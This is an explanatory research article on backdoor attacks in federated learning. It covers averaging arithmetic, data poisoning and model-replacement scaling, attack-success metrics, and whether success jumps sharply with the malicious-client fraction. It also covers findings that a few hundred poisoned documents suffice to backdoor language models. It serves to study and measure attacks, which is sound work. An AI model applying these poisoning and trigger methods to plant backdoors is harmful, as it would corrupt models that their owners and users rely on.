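# Phase transitions in backdoor attack success as the fraction of malicious clients grows in federated training

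## Federated training, backdoors and how their success is measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each client, such as a phone, hospital or company, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The server combines these changes. Because it never receives the data, it can do little to check what a client trained on. An attacker can use this to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the finished model give an answer the attacker chose whenever an input carries a certain mark, called the trigger. The backdoor does not change the model's behaviour on other inputs.

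How well the backdoor works depends on the malicious fraction, written ρ, which is the share of all clients that the attacker controls or whose data are poisoned. In several experiments the dependence is steep. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, trained language models to answer trivia questions across ten clients, with the trigger in a tenth of the training data of each affected client. At ρ = 0.1, fewer than 1% of triggered questions drew the attacker's answer. At ρ = 0.4, more than 60% did, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed roughly where it was. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, also worked with ten clients, and one of their five attacks succeeded on 13% of triggered prompts with one malicious client, 15% with two and 73% with three. (Two of the other four followed the same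 course, from 0% to 2% and then to 20% and 31%. The remaining two did not rise steadily.)

Four malicious clients bring four times as much poisoned data as one, so some increase in attack success is expected. But in the trivia experiment, success rose more than sixtyfold when the number of malicious clients quadrupled, while the model's performance on ordinary tasks barely changed.

### One round of federated averaging

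The standard way of combining the clients' work is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the current parameters $w_t$, picks a random sample $S_t$ of the clients and sends them the model. Each sampled client $k$ then trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for a few passes, and returns its update $\Delta_k$, the difference between the parameters it ended with and the parameters it received. The server takes the mean of the updates, weighted by how many examples each client has, and adds it to the model:

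$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\,\Delta_k$$

Suppose that a single parameter stands at 2.0 and that the server has sampled three clients.

| Client | Examples | Weight | Update | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.03 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.06 |

The contributions sum to +0.02, so the parameter moves to 2.02. Client A's training had taken it to 2.5, but only a tenth of that change enters the average, and client C's update more than cancels it. The same arithmetic applies to each of the about 16.8 million parameters that Chen and colleagues trained.

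Published experiments vary the rule slightly, which affects how much one client can change the model. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the average by a server learning rate, which sets how far the model moves each round. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standardised tests for backdoor attacks and defences, gives every client the same weight, so a malicious client gains nothing by overstating how much data it has. In the example above, equal weights would move the parameter to about 2.17 instead of 2.02. Servers can also replace the plain average with robust aggregation, a family of rules that limit the influence of unusual updates.

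### How a backdoor gets into the model

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the example that much later work builds on. They planted a backdoor in a detector of American traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. They copied training photographs of stop signs, pasted the square onto the copies, labelled them as speed-limit signs and added them to the training data. The trained detector classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered copies. The training was not federated, so there were no updates from honest clients to dilute the effect of the poisoned examples.

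In text, a trigger can be an odd string of letters or a common word, such as "Firstly", which was one of the triggers in the trivia experiment. A trigger can also be a feature that inputs already have. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label green cars as birds, a backdoor that works without altering the picture.

An attacker in federated training can poison data or manipulate updates. In data poisoning, a client trains normally on data that contain triggered examples with false labels, and averaging dilutes its update as much as any other. In update manipulation, which many papers call model poisoning, the attacker alters the training procedure or the update itself. The simplest method is to multiply the update. If client A in the example returned +5.0 instead of +0.5, its contribution to the average would be +0.5 and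 the parameter would land at 2.47, almost exactly where A's own training had put it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. In their experiments, a single manipulated update in one round raised backdoor success to almost 100%, while data poisoning alone in one round failed to plant the backdoor.

A malicious fraction is hard to interpret without knowing whether the attacker used data poisoning or model replacement. With repeated attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that an attacker who used model replacement and controlled 1% of clients did as well as a data poisoner with 20%. The steep rises described at the start come from attacks at the weaker end of this range. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, every client is honest, but those that unknowingly receive poisoned examples in third-party data still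 count towards ρ. Chen and colleagues' malicious clients poison half of their data and also scale their updates, but only by a factor of 1.2. Doubling the updates made the model produce repetitive nonsense.

A backdoor attacker wants to avoid that collapse. Sun and colleagues separate targeted attacks, their name for backdoors, from untargeted ones, which aim to make the model worse at its main task. Anyone who tests the model will notice an untargeted attack, because overall accuracy falls. A backdoor leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged, and the person testing the model usually does not know which trigger to try.

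### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers therefore describe a backdoored model. Write $\hat{y}(x)$ for the model's answer to input $x$, $y$ for the true class, $y_t$ for the target class (the attacker's chosen answer) and $T(x)$ for the input with the trigger added. In the notation of *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoored inputs, the two measures are probabilities over ordinary test data:

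$$\text{clean accuracy} = P\big[\hat{y}(x) = y\big]$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = P\big[\hat{y}(T(x)) = y_t \,\big|\, y \neq y_t\big]$$

Other papers call them main-task accuracy and backdoor accuracy. The condition after the bar in the second line excludes inputs whose true class is already the target. For example, if 100 of 1,000 test images show birds and the attacker wants every image with the trigger labelled "bird", the attack success rate (ASR) is measured on only the other 900. If the model labels 540 of those 900 images "bird" when they carry the trigger, the ASR is 60%.

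If the success rate includes test images that already belong to the target class, here birds, a model with no backdoor scores 10% by recognising the birds correctly. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried plain data poisoning with a small pixel pattern as the trigger, the attack failed completely, but they still reported a backdoor accuracy of 10% because a tenth of the images were birds.

Even with the condition in place, an unattacked model rarely scores exactly zero, because some of its mistakes fall on the target class. With ten classes that share is small. With two classes every mistake on a non-target input counts as a success, so the rate starts at the model's error rate on the other class. Chen and colleagues tested attacked models on a two-class task, judging whether a film review is positive or negative. The models trained with plain averaging gave the attacker's answer for 20% to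 54% of inputs without the trigger and 51% to 76% of inputs with it. If half of the test sentences already carried the target label, a model that made no mistakes would score 50%, so much of the second range may have nothing to do with the backdoor. The backdoor's effect was much clearer in the same team's attacks that made a model produce insults. In one of them, the Llama model gave the attacker's output for 71% of triggered prompts and none of the untriggered ones.

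The trigger can also cause errors by itself. The honestly trained detector of Gu and colleagues fell from 90.0% accuracy on clean signs to 82.0% on signs with a yellow square, which hides part of the sign. These were errors of every kind, so only some of them would count towards a chosen target. The problem is more serious with triggers that the attacker computes by optimisation. Dao and colleagues recorded success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any client had sent a poisoned update, because the computed pattern already resembled the target class as the model had learned it. If one curve starts at 60% and another at 1%, and both end at the same height, poisoning has had a smaller effect in the first. The safest starting point for a curve is the success rate of a model trained with no malicious clients and tested with the same trigger.

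The attack success rate and clean accuracy must also come from the same round, because the model changes every time the server averages. Pairing the peak success rate from one round with the clean accuracy from another may give a combination that no single model achieved. After the single-round attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, success on word prediction jumped to nearly 100% and then declined gradually, while success on images dropped, recovered and only later faded.

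Papers report attack success in different ways, and the choice can noticeably shift the curve of success against the fraction of malicious clients. Dao and colleagues give both the highest success rate in any round and the mean over the last 30 rounds of the attack. With a tenth of clients malicious, a fixed trigger and plain averaging on CIFAR-10, the two figures were 70.5% and 58.2%. Under one robust aggregation rule they were 100% and 11.3%. They measure clean accuracy in separate runs without any attack, which is sensible for judging how much accuracy a defence loses but cannot show whether accuracy held up while the backdoor was active. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, measure both success rate and clean accuracy in the attacked runs, averaging each over the rounds of the attack and separately over the rounds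 after it.

### How alike the clients' data are

The average mixes poisoned updates with honest ones, so its value depends partly on how closely the honest updates agree, which in turn depends on the clients' data. The simplest assumption is that client data are independent and identically distributed (IID), as if all the examples had been shuffled and dealt at random. Each client's data are then a small random sample of the whole, and the error a client tries to reduce equals, on average, the error over all clients' data. Otherwise the data are non-IID, or heterogeneous, and an update that improves the model for one client may make it worse for the rest.

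McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so most clients held images of only two digits. With one typical setting, federated averaging took 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data and 229 rounds on the sorted data.

Most backdoor experiments use a milder split, drawing each client's mix of categories from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over proportions, with a parameter α. A large α gives all clients nearly the same mix, and a small α gives each client mostly one or a few categories. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set α to 0.9, and Dao and colleagues set it to 0.5. Chen and colleagues also use 0.9, but their categories are bands of text length, so the same α describes a different kind of unevenness. Sun and colleagues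 don't have to choose an α because they use digits from 3,383 people, whose handwriting differs. The main trivia experiments of Zhao and colleagues used IID data, so the steep rise does not require heterogeneous clients.

Whether heterogeneity helps the attacker is less clear than some papers suggest. Chen and colleagues write that it substantially amplifies the attack, but under plain averaging they measured the lowest mean attack success, 56%, at α = 0.1, the most uneven setting. Success rose to 62%, 68% and 73% at α = 0.5, 10 and 100, and was 66% with fully IID data.

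Honest clients may or may not hold examples of the inputs the attacker targets, and this kind of unevenness directly affects backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues arranged their data so that only the attacker had pictures of green cars. They note that the attack still works if honest clients have similar pictures, but that the backdoor then fades sooner. In the handwriting experiment of Sun and colleagues, the backdoor was to read certain people's 7s as 1s, and honest clients could hold correctly labeled 7s by those same people. Whenever the server sampled such a client, the client's update worked against the backdoor.

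## What would make the rise a phase transition

In physics, a phase transition is a change in the state of a large system as some outside condition passes a particular value. Iron, for example, loses its magnetism when heated above about 770 °C. The condition the experimenter varies, here temperature, is the control parameter. The order parameter, here magnetisation, is zero in one state and non-zero in the other. The critical point is the value of the control parameter at which the state changes.

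For backdoors, the control parameter is the malicious fraction ρ, the critical point is the critical fraction, and the order parameter is the attack success rate minus the rate for an unattacked model given the same trigger. These labels fit any rising curve, even a straight line. A phase transition also requires the curve to develop a kink or jump in the limit of infinitely many interacting parts. In a finite system the order parameter changes smoothly, though sometimes quickly. A lump of iron has so many atoms that its curve looks the same as the limit, but Zhao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues measured their steep rises with ten clients.

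Random-graph theory, which Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi founded around 1960, has more exact terms for this. Take n points and join each pair with probability p. While the average point has fewer than one link, the largest connected cluster holds a negligible share of the points. Once the average exceeds one, a single giant cluster holds a substantial share. The chance that such a cluster exists therefore climbs from near 0 to near 1 around p = 1/n. The width of this climb is the distance between the values of p at which the chance is 10% and 90%. The threshold is sharp if this width, divided by the critical value of p, shrinks towards zero as n grows.

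Some thresholds never become sharp. The chance that a random graph contains a triangle also climbs around p = 1/n, but at p = c/n it is close to 1 − exp(−c³/6) for every large n, so a larger graph does not make the climb steeper. The chance rises from 15% at c = 1 to 74% at c = 2, almost the same figures that Chen and colleagues measured with two and three malicious clients. Ehud Friedgut proved in 1999 that thresholds stay wide in this way only for properties that are approximately equivalent to containing some small pattern, such as a triangle.

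Dividing by the critical value matters for backdoors too. Suppose three malicious clients were always enough, however many honest clients took part. The critical fraction would be about 0.3 with ten clients and 0.003 with a thousand. As the number of clients grew, the rise would look narrower on a graph of success against ρ but would stay the same on a graph of success against the number of malicious clients.

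### Four shapes of curve

The simplest possibility is that attack success rises gradually, with each additional malicious client adding roughly the same amount until the curve levels off.

A curve can also be steep and still perfectly smooth. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derived such a curve exactly for a single artificial neuron that learns to separate two classes. The training is central, with no clients, and the attacker poisons a share of one class's examples. If the neuron can learn only a linear rule, and the poisoned examples are rare but the trigger strong, then

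$$\text{ASR} = \Phi\!\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{e}{e+2}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, S measures how far apart the two classes lie compared with the noise in the data, and e is the poisoned share multiplied by the square of the trigger's strength. When S is 4, the attack succeeds on 0.9% of triggered inputs at e = 0.5, 55% at e = 2 and 93% at e = 4. With a fixed trigger, quadrupling the poisoned share from e = 0.5 therefore raises success from under 1% to more than half, much as in the trivia experiment. But the formula has no critical point and no system size that could sharpen the curve.

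A sharp threshold and this S-curve look the same in any one experiment. An experimenter can tell them apart by repeating the sweep with a larger system, because the rise gets narrower if the threshold is sharp.

The last shape is a discontinuous jump. It comes with bistability, meaning that over some range of ρ, training under identical conditions can settle in either of two stable states, backdoor absent or backdoor present, depending on where it started. Suppose that success jumps from low to high when ρ rises past 0.3, but on the way back down stays high until ρ falls below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.3, the outcome depends on the model's history, a dependence called hysteresis. Similarly, very pure water can stay liquid several degrees below its freezing point, while ice at the same temperature stays frozen.

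*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) formally defines a tipping point for client participation in training, and the definition carries over easily to backdoors. Let $x_t$ be the share of clients participating in round t, and let a function F give the next round's share, so that $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$. A fixed point is a share that F leaves unchanged. A tipping point is an unstable fixed point between two stable ones. Participation falls to the lower stable value if it starts slightly below the tipping point and rises to the higher one if it starts slightly above. For backdoors, x would be the strength of the backdoor in the model. The paper also rules out tipping points when F always brings two different starting values closer together, because F then has only one fixed point and earlier values have no lasting effect.

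### A sharp threshold that can be calculated

One sharp threshold in federated training follows from probability alone. Suppose the server draws k clients independently, each of them malicious with probability ρ. The chance that malicious clients form a strict majority of the draw is

$$P(\text{majority}) = \sum_{j > k/2} \binom{k}{j}\,\rho^{j}(1-\rho)^{k-j}$$

| Malicious fraction ρ | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
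|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.40 | 17% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.45 | 26% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 38% | 46% | 49% |
| 0.55 | 50% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 0.60 | 63% | 97% | over 99.9% |

(The chance at ρ = 0.5 is below 50% because an even number of clients can tie.)

With ten clients the chance rises gradually, and with a thousand it rises almost in a single step at ρ = ½. The malicious share of a draw varies around ρ with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√k, so the width of the rise is proportional to 1/√k and is a tenth as large with a thousand clients as with ten. Plotted against (ρ − ½)√k instead of ρ, the curves for large k nearly coincide. Physicists use this method, called finite-size scaling, to infer how an infinite system would behave from several finite ones.

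The k in the formula is the number of clients in a single round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that an aggregation rule's tolerance generally applies to the clients in each round, whatever the malicious share of the whole population. A federation of a million phones that samples ten at a time therefore has the gradual curve in the first column. The curve also moves to the left over many rounds. At ρ = 0.4 and k = 100, a malicious majority is rare in any one round, but the chance that at least one of 100 rounds has one is about 82%.

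*FedVal* (2023) contains a similar calculation for a federation with 10% malicious clients, 30 clients per round and a defence that works with up to 40% malicious clients. It concludes that the attacker will very probably exceed that limit at least once in 25,000 rounds. However, it counts rounds with nine or more malicious clients, and nine is only 30% of 30. The attacker needs thirteen to exceed 40%, and the chance of that happening at least once in 25,000 rounds is about 6%. *FedLNS* (2026), another defence, uses the chance of a malicious majority to decide when it has records from enough clients to start screening updates.

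The calculation matters for robust aggregation rules with a breakdown point of one half, because it gives the chance that a round falls outside their guarantee. This is not the chance that a backdoor succeeds. A malicious majority has no special significance for plain averaging.

### Measurements that would separate the shapes

Testing closely spaced fractions of malicious clients distinguishes a gradual rise from a steep one. Ten equally weighted clients allow only steps of 0.1. The jump in Chen and colleagues' experiment occurred between two neighbouring values, so more runs with ten clients could not show what happens between them. A hundred clients would allow steps of 0.01.

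Experimenters also need to repeat each setting with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run, and report the result of every run, because a mean success rate of 50% could come from ten runs near 50% or from five near 0% and five near 100%. Even a clear split could result either from bistability or from chance putting runs on different sides of a sharp threshold.

Testing whether the rise narrows requires running the whole sweep at several client counts, and it is hard to keep everything else equal. Dividing a fixed dataset among more clients leaves each with less data to train on, which may itself change the curve. The share of clients sampled per round also matters, because the majority threshold depends on how many are drawn.

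Testing for hysteresis requires a different procedure, in which the experimenter raises ρ step by step and then lowers it again, continuing each time from the model already trained. Training at each step must go on until attack success stops changing, because otherwise a backdoor that is slowly fading will look like one that has settled.

| Shape | Fine grid of fractions | Sweeps with more clients | Individual runs in mid-rise | Raising, then lowering ρ |
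|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise | Many intermediate values over a wide range | Relative width stays the same | Cluster around the mean | Same curve both ways |
| Steep S-curve | Intermediate values over a narrow range | Relative width stays the same | Cluster around the mean, with more scatter | Same curve both ways |
| Sharp threshold | Intermediate values over a narrow range | Relative width shrinks towards zero | May split | Same curve both ways |
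| Discontinuous jump | A gap in single runs, which averaging can hide | The gap remains | Split into two groups | Two different curves |

### Three averaged points fit all four

Most published sweeps provide much less than this. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, trained a traffic-sign classifier with 20 clients and no server, each client averaging its model with those of its neighbours. In a network where a few clients had many neighbours and most had few, plain averaging gave mean attack success rates of 24%, 49% and 60% at malicious fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%. The standard deviations over three runs were 13, 21 and 6 percentage points.

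The means fit a gradual rise, since a straight line through 26%, 44% and 62% comes within 5 points of each. They also fit an S-curve that starts near zero, climbs fastest around ρ = 0.12 and levels off at 61%, passing through about 23%, 54% and 60%. With 200 clients, the S-curve might climb over a narrower range of ρ, which would make it a sharp threshold, but Pan and Tang used only 20 clients.

A jump fits the published figures just as well. For example, runs could end only near 25% or near 60%, with all runs low at ρ = 0.1, all high at ρ = 0.3, and the three runs at ρ = 0.2 giving 61%, 61% and 25%. Those three have a mean of 49% and a standard deviation of 21 points, as published. Runs of 29%, 49% and 70% would give the same mean and standard deviation without a jump. Reporting the three individual results would have shown which of these happened.

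### How federated-learning papers use the term

Pan and Tang also apply the term "phase transition" to backdoor success itself, which is unusual. In that test they varied the size of the malicious updates and held the number of attackers fixed. For the traffic-sign model, they tried five sizes, from 0.01 to 3 times that of an honest update, with three runs each, and found a highly nonlinear rise. For a text classifier, they found a smooth rise and concluded that the two kinds of model respond differently. But by their formulas, the text attackers' size limit started at six times the size of an honest update, so the two sweeps do not overlap, and the text sweep may have begun above any steep part of the curve.

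Their theory does not predict a transition either. They compare the backdoor to an infection whose strength at each client is an entry in a vector s. In every round, averaging with neighbours (the matrix W) dilutes it, honest training (Λ) wears some of it away, and the attackers inject more (u):

$$s(t+1) = (I - \Lambda)\,W\,s(t) + u$$

Pan and Tang prove that this equation settles to a single steady state whatever the starting point, which rules out bistability. The steady state is also proportional to the injection u, so doubling u doubles the infection everywhere. If attack success does rise abruptly, the cause must lie in the step from infection strength to the model's answers, which the equation leaves out.

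In *Spectral Sentinel*, Mishra (2025) uses "phase transition" differently, to describe whether a server can detect malicious updates at all. Mishra places the transition at σ²f² = 0.25, where σ² is the variance of honest updates and f is the attackers' share, and argues that above this value attackers can imitate honest updates too well for any test to detect them. The short proof does not derive this threshold. Zhao and colleagues describe rise, peak and decay phases, but these are stages of training at a fixed ρ.

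*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) comes closest to claiming hysteresis. It suggests that a backdoor becomes "effectively irreversible" once the malicious fraction exceeds a small threshold. The experiments used fractions of 10%, 15% and 25%, and the attack was already strong at 10%, so they include no point below the supposed threshold. Another test removed the attackers after 400 epochs, and the backdoor outlasted those of rival methods. This test covers only the lowering half of a hysteresis test, and it drops the fraction to zero in one step. The backdoor could also outlast its rivals while slowly fading, whereas a second stable state would have to last indefinitely.

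No published study seems to have compared the width of the rise at several client counts. Some studies have varied the number of clients for other reasons, with mixed results. In *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022), which tested models trained on graphs, one attack weakened dramatically as clients were added, while another, which splits the trigger among the attackers, stayed about as effective. The largest test, with 100 clients, also used smaller malicious fractions, so it does not isolate the effect of the number of clients. *Let's Focus* (2024) compared one attacker among five clients with one among ten. Success was less than twice as high with five clients, but the malicious fraction and the number of clients changed together. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) reports a slight increase in attack success between 20 and 100 participants under two defences.

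Two studies of attacks other than backdoors also disagree about whether the total number of clients matters. *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) kept the attackers at 30% of clients and found them more effective among 30 clients than among 10, possibly because there were more attackers. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) found that the total number of clients made almost no difference when the server sampled 2.5% of them per round.

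## What the malicious fraction counts

"Ten per cent malicious" can mean that the attacker controls a tenth of all clients, of the clients the server picks in each round, of the training examples, or of the weight in the server's average. If a defence discards suspicious updates, the malicious share of the remaining updates is different again. These figures can differ tenfold within one experiment, so a threshold of 10% on one scale may be 1% on another.

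### From clients to training examples

Let q be the share of its own data that each malicious client poisons. If all clients hold equally many examples, the poisoned share of the whole training set is

$$\varphi = \rho\, q$$

Suppose a backdoor took hold whenever φ passed 2%. The critical fraction would be 0.2 if malicious clients poisoned a tenth of their data, 0.04 if they poisoned half and 0.02 if they poisoned all of it. Published experiments vary about as widely:

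| Experiment | ρ | q | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, one affected client in ten | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| Dao and colleagues, images | 0.1 | 31% | 3.1% |
| Dao and colleagues, text | 0.1 | 100% | 10% |
| Zhao and colleagues, four affected clients in ten | 0.4 | 10% | 4% |
| *More is Better (Mostly)*, split trigger | 0.4 | 20% | 8% |
| Chen and colleagues, three malicious clients in ten | 0.3 | 50% | 15% |

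The first three rows have the same malicious fraction, but the third has ten times as much poison as the first. When clients differ in size, the formula no longer holds and φ has to be calculated by counting examples. Unequal sizes are common because a Dirichlet split usually gives clients different amounts of data, as Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues note in *Attack of the Tails* (2020). Some experimenters also give every malicious client the same poisoned dataset, so adding malicious clients raises φ without adding new poisoned examples.

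The poisoned share of the data does not determine attack success on its own either. Zhao and colleagues also spread the poison evenly over all ten clients. Attack success passed 70% with 2% of each client's data poisoned, and levelled off near 95% from 6% upwards. With four affected clients, they report success above 60% at an overall poisoned share φ of 4%. Concentrating twice as many poisoned examples in four clients thus seems to have worked no better than spreading the smaller number over ten. Perhaps a client's update does not grow in proportion to its poisoned data, so that extra examples in one client add less than the first few in another.

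The same team found that the smallest q that gave 60% success fell as ρ rose. This is weak evidence about whether spreading the poison helps. The required q would fall even if only φ mattered, because the same total divided among more clients leaves less in each.

### Weight in the average

In the earlier example with three clients, one malicious client is a third of the clients. Under federated averaging, it has 10% of the weight if it holds the least data and 60% if it holds the most. With equal weights, it has a third of the weight in either case.

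Model replacement gives an attacker more influence without changing ρ, φ or the attacker's nominal weight. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, attackers multiply their updates by the ratio of the round's total examples to their own. With 30 clients holding equal numbers of examples, the factor is 30, which exactly cancels the averaging. One malicious client, 3.3% of the round, then moves the model as far as 30 malicious clients sending the same update unscaled.

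When several attackers are selected for the same round, Sun and colleagues assume they divide this one update among themselves, so a second attacker adds nothing. In such an experiment, ρ mainly determines how often a round contains at least one attacker.

### How many malicious updates reach a round

Suppose M of N clients are malicious and the server draws k of them at random. The number of malicious clients in the round follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement:

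$$P(j) = \frac{\binom{M}{j}\binom{N-M}{k-j}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

For 100 clients and ten draws, a common set-up that Lachnit and Karame also use, it gives these shares of rounds:

| Malicious clients out of 100 | None in the round | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | – | – |
| 4 | 65% | 30% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 33% | 41% | 20% | 6% |
| 20 | 10% | 27% | 32% | 32% |

With four malicious clients, about 65% of rounds contain none of them. With ten, the average round contains one, but about 33% of rounds contain none and 6% contain at least three. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* recommends the exact formula for small federations. Treating the draws as independent is a good approximation for large populations, and even here it only changes the 33% to 35%.

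The unevenness matters less as training goes on. With ten malicious clients, 300 rounds include 300 malicious updates on average (standard deviation 16), while ten rounds include 10 (standard deviation 3). Short runs at the same ρ can therefore include quite different numbers of malicious updates, and this alone could scatter the results where the success curve is steep.

When more clients are drawn per round, malicious clients appear in more rounds, but each of their updates has less weight. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) considers a federation of 100 clients, five of them malicious, with 20 drawn per round. About 68% of rounds contain at least one malicious client, compared with 42% if ten were drawn. With equal weights, each malicious update makes up a twentieth of the round's average when 20 clients are drawn and a tenth when ten are drawn.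 Averaged over all rounds, malicious updates have 5% of the weight in both cases.

The same paper reports that its simulation software, Flower, lets the experimenter fix the proportion of malicious clients, but a client that behaves honestly in one round may attack in a later one. If the software keeps reassigning the role, most clients will eventually have attacked at least once. A setting of 20% then describes the share of malicious updates in a typical round rather than a fixed group of clients.

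A defence can also make the server accept fewer malicious updates than attackers send. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) tests a defence with one to five malicious clients among the ten in each round, so its maximum of 50% is a fraction of the clients in a round, not of the whole population. In another of its tests, the defence accepted malicious updates during two warm-up rounds, when attack success was about 20%, and then rejected all 98 that followed. A graph of attack success against the nominal malicious fraction would show this run at the same fraction as an undefended run in which all 100 updates entered the model.

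### Forced and random participation

Many experimenters decide when attackers take part rather than leaving it to chance. Wang and colleagues distinguish a fixed pool, in which attackers take part only when the server happens to select them, from a fixed frequency, in which an attacker takes part at regular intervals. In a third design, all attackers take part in every round while the attack lasts.

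*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) defends the fixed frequency, arguing that it reduces variance and makes methods easier to compare. The paper treats it as an approximation of random sampling when malicious clients are rare and a round contains at most one. If one of 100 clients is malicious and ten are drawn at random per round, the attacker appears every tenth round on average, though 12% of waits last longer than 20 rounds. If ten of the 100 are malicious, about 26% of rounds contain two or more, so the condition of at most one per round no longer holds.

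Sun and colleagues compared the fixed schedule with random sampling at the same average rate. At a malicious fraction of 3.3%, the fixed schedule put one attacker in every round, and at 0.33% it put one in every tenth. The two designs behaved similarly, but the fixed schedule was slightly stronger. By the formula above, random sampling at 3.3% leaves about 36% of rounds without an attacker, while other rounds have several who share a single update, which may explain the fixed schedule's small advantage.

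How clients are selected for each round seems to matter more for the distributed attack, in which each malicious client trains on one piece of a trigger and the attacker later uses the whole trigger. The original experiments forced a set number of attackers into each round. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) calls this unrealistic, because a server that cannot identify malicious clients cannot select a set number of them. With random selection, the distributed attack failed against plain averaging on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. But random selection also made the malicious share of each round much smaller than in the original experiments. The attack may have failed because its attackers no longer appeared together, or because there were fewer of them in each round.

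BackFed, the test suite by Dao and colleagues, puts different attacks under common rules. In its main experiments the attacker controls 10% of clients, the server samples at random, and every malicious client it draws during a 300-round window sends a poisoned update. CIFAR-10 is split among 100 clients, with ten per round. FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, is split among 3,550 writers, with 30 per round. Under plain averaging, mean attack success over the last 30 rounds of the window was:

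| Attack | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 58.2% | 65.2% |
| Distributed trigger | 37.8% | 0.2% |
| Edge-case (rare natural inputs as triggers) | 46.6% | 91.6% |
| A3FL (optimised patch) | 96.9% | 60.1% |
| IBA (trigger from a trained generator) | 100.0% | 97.6% |

All ten figures belong to the same malicious fraction. On FEMNIST they run from almost nothing to almost complete success, so a critical fraction measured with one attack says little about another. (The optimised triggers have a head start, because they can fool a model before any poisoning.)

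Dao and colleagues attribute the distributed attack's weak results to attackers not participating together. They report that the attack becomes stronger and longer-lasting when attackers are forced to participate as in the original experiments, but give no figures. Their explanation fits CIFAR-10 better than FEMNIST. With 30 clients per round, only about 4% of FEMNIST rounds would lack an attacker, and the average round would have three. The complete FEMNIST trigger is only 4 by 4 pixels, so each attacker's piece is tiny, which may weaken the attack as much as the timing does.

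Wang and colleagues varied the attack frequency in one design, from one round in 100 to every round, and the malicious share of clients in the other, from 0.5% to 5%. Fewer attacks slowed the backdoor but did not prevent it if training went on long enough, so a critical fraction also depends on how long training runs.

### Fraction or number

The graph-network experiments in *More is Better (Mostly)* suggest that the fraction of malicious clients matters more than their number, which would make three malicious clients less dangerous among a thousand than among ten. In tests with 5, 10 and 20 clients, all taking part in every round, an attack from a single client weakened as clients were added, while a split-trigger attack from 40% of the clients held steady. The paper's explanation is that a lone attacker contributes less to a larger average, while a constant proportion contributes the same.

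But the experiments divided one dataset among more and more clients. With 20 clients, the lone attacker held about a quarter as much data as with five, and so poisoned a quarter as many examples. The group poisoned about the same number each time. The results therefore fit a rule based on the number of poisoned examples just as well as one based on the fraction of malicious clients. The lone attacker's task also became harder, because its trigger combined the pieces that the group would have used, and the number of pieces grew from two to eight.

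A further test with 100 clients gives results for both attacks at 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% malicious clients. In the lone-attacker case, only one of the 100 clients is malicious at every setting, and the percentage only determines how many pieces its trigger has.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for the number from centralised training. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 scattered poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is, by more than 50.

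The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The threshold stayed between 100 and 250 documents, even though the share of poisoned text that worked fell more than twentyfold.

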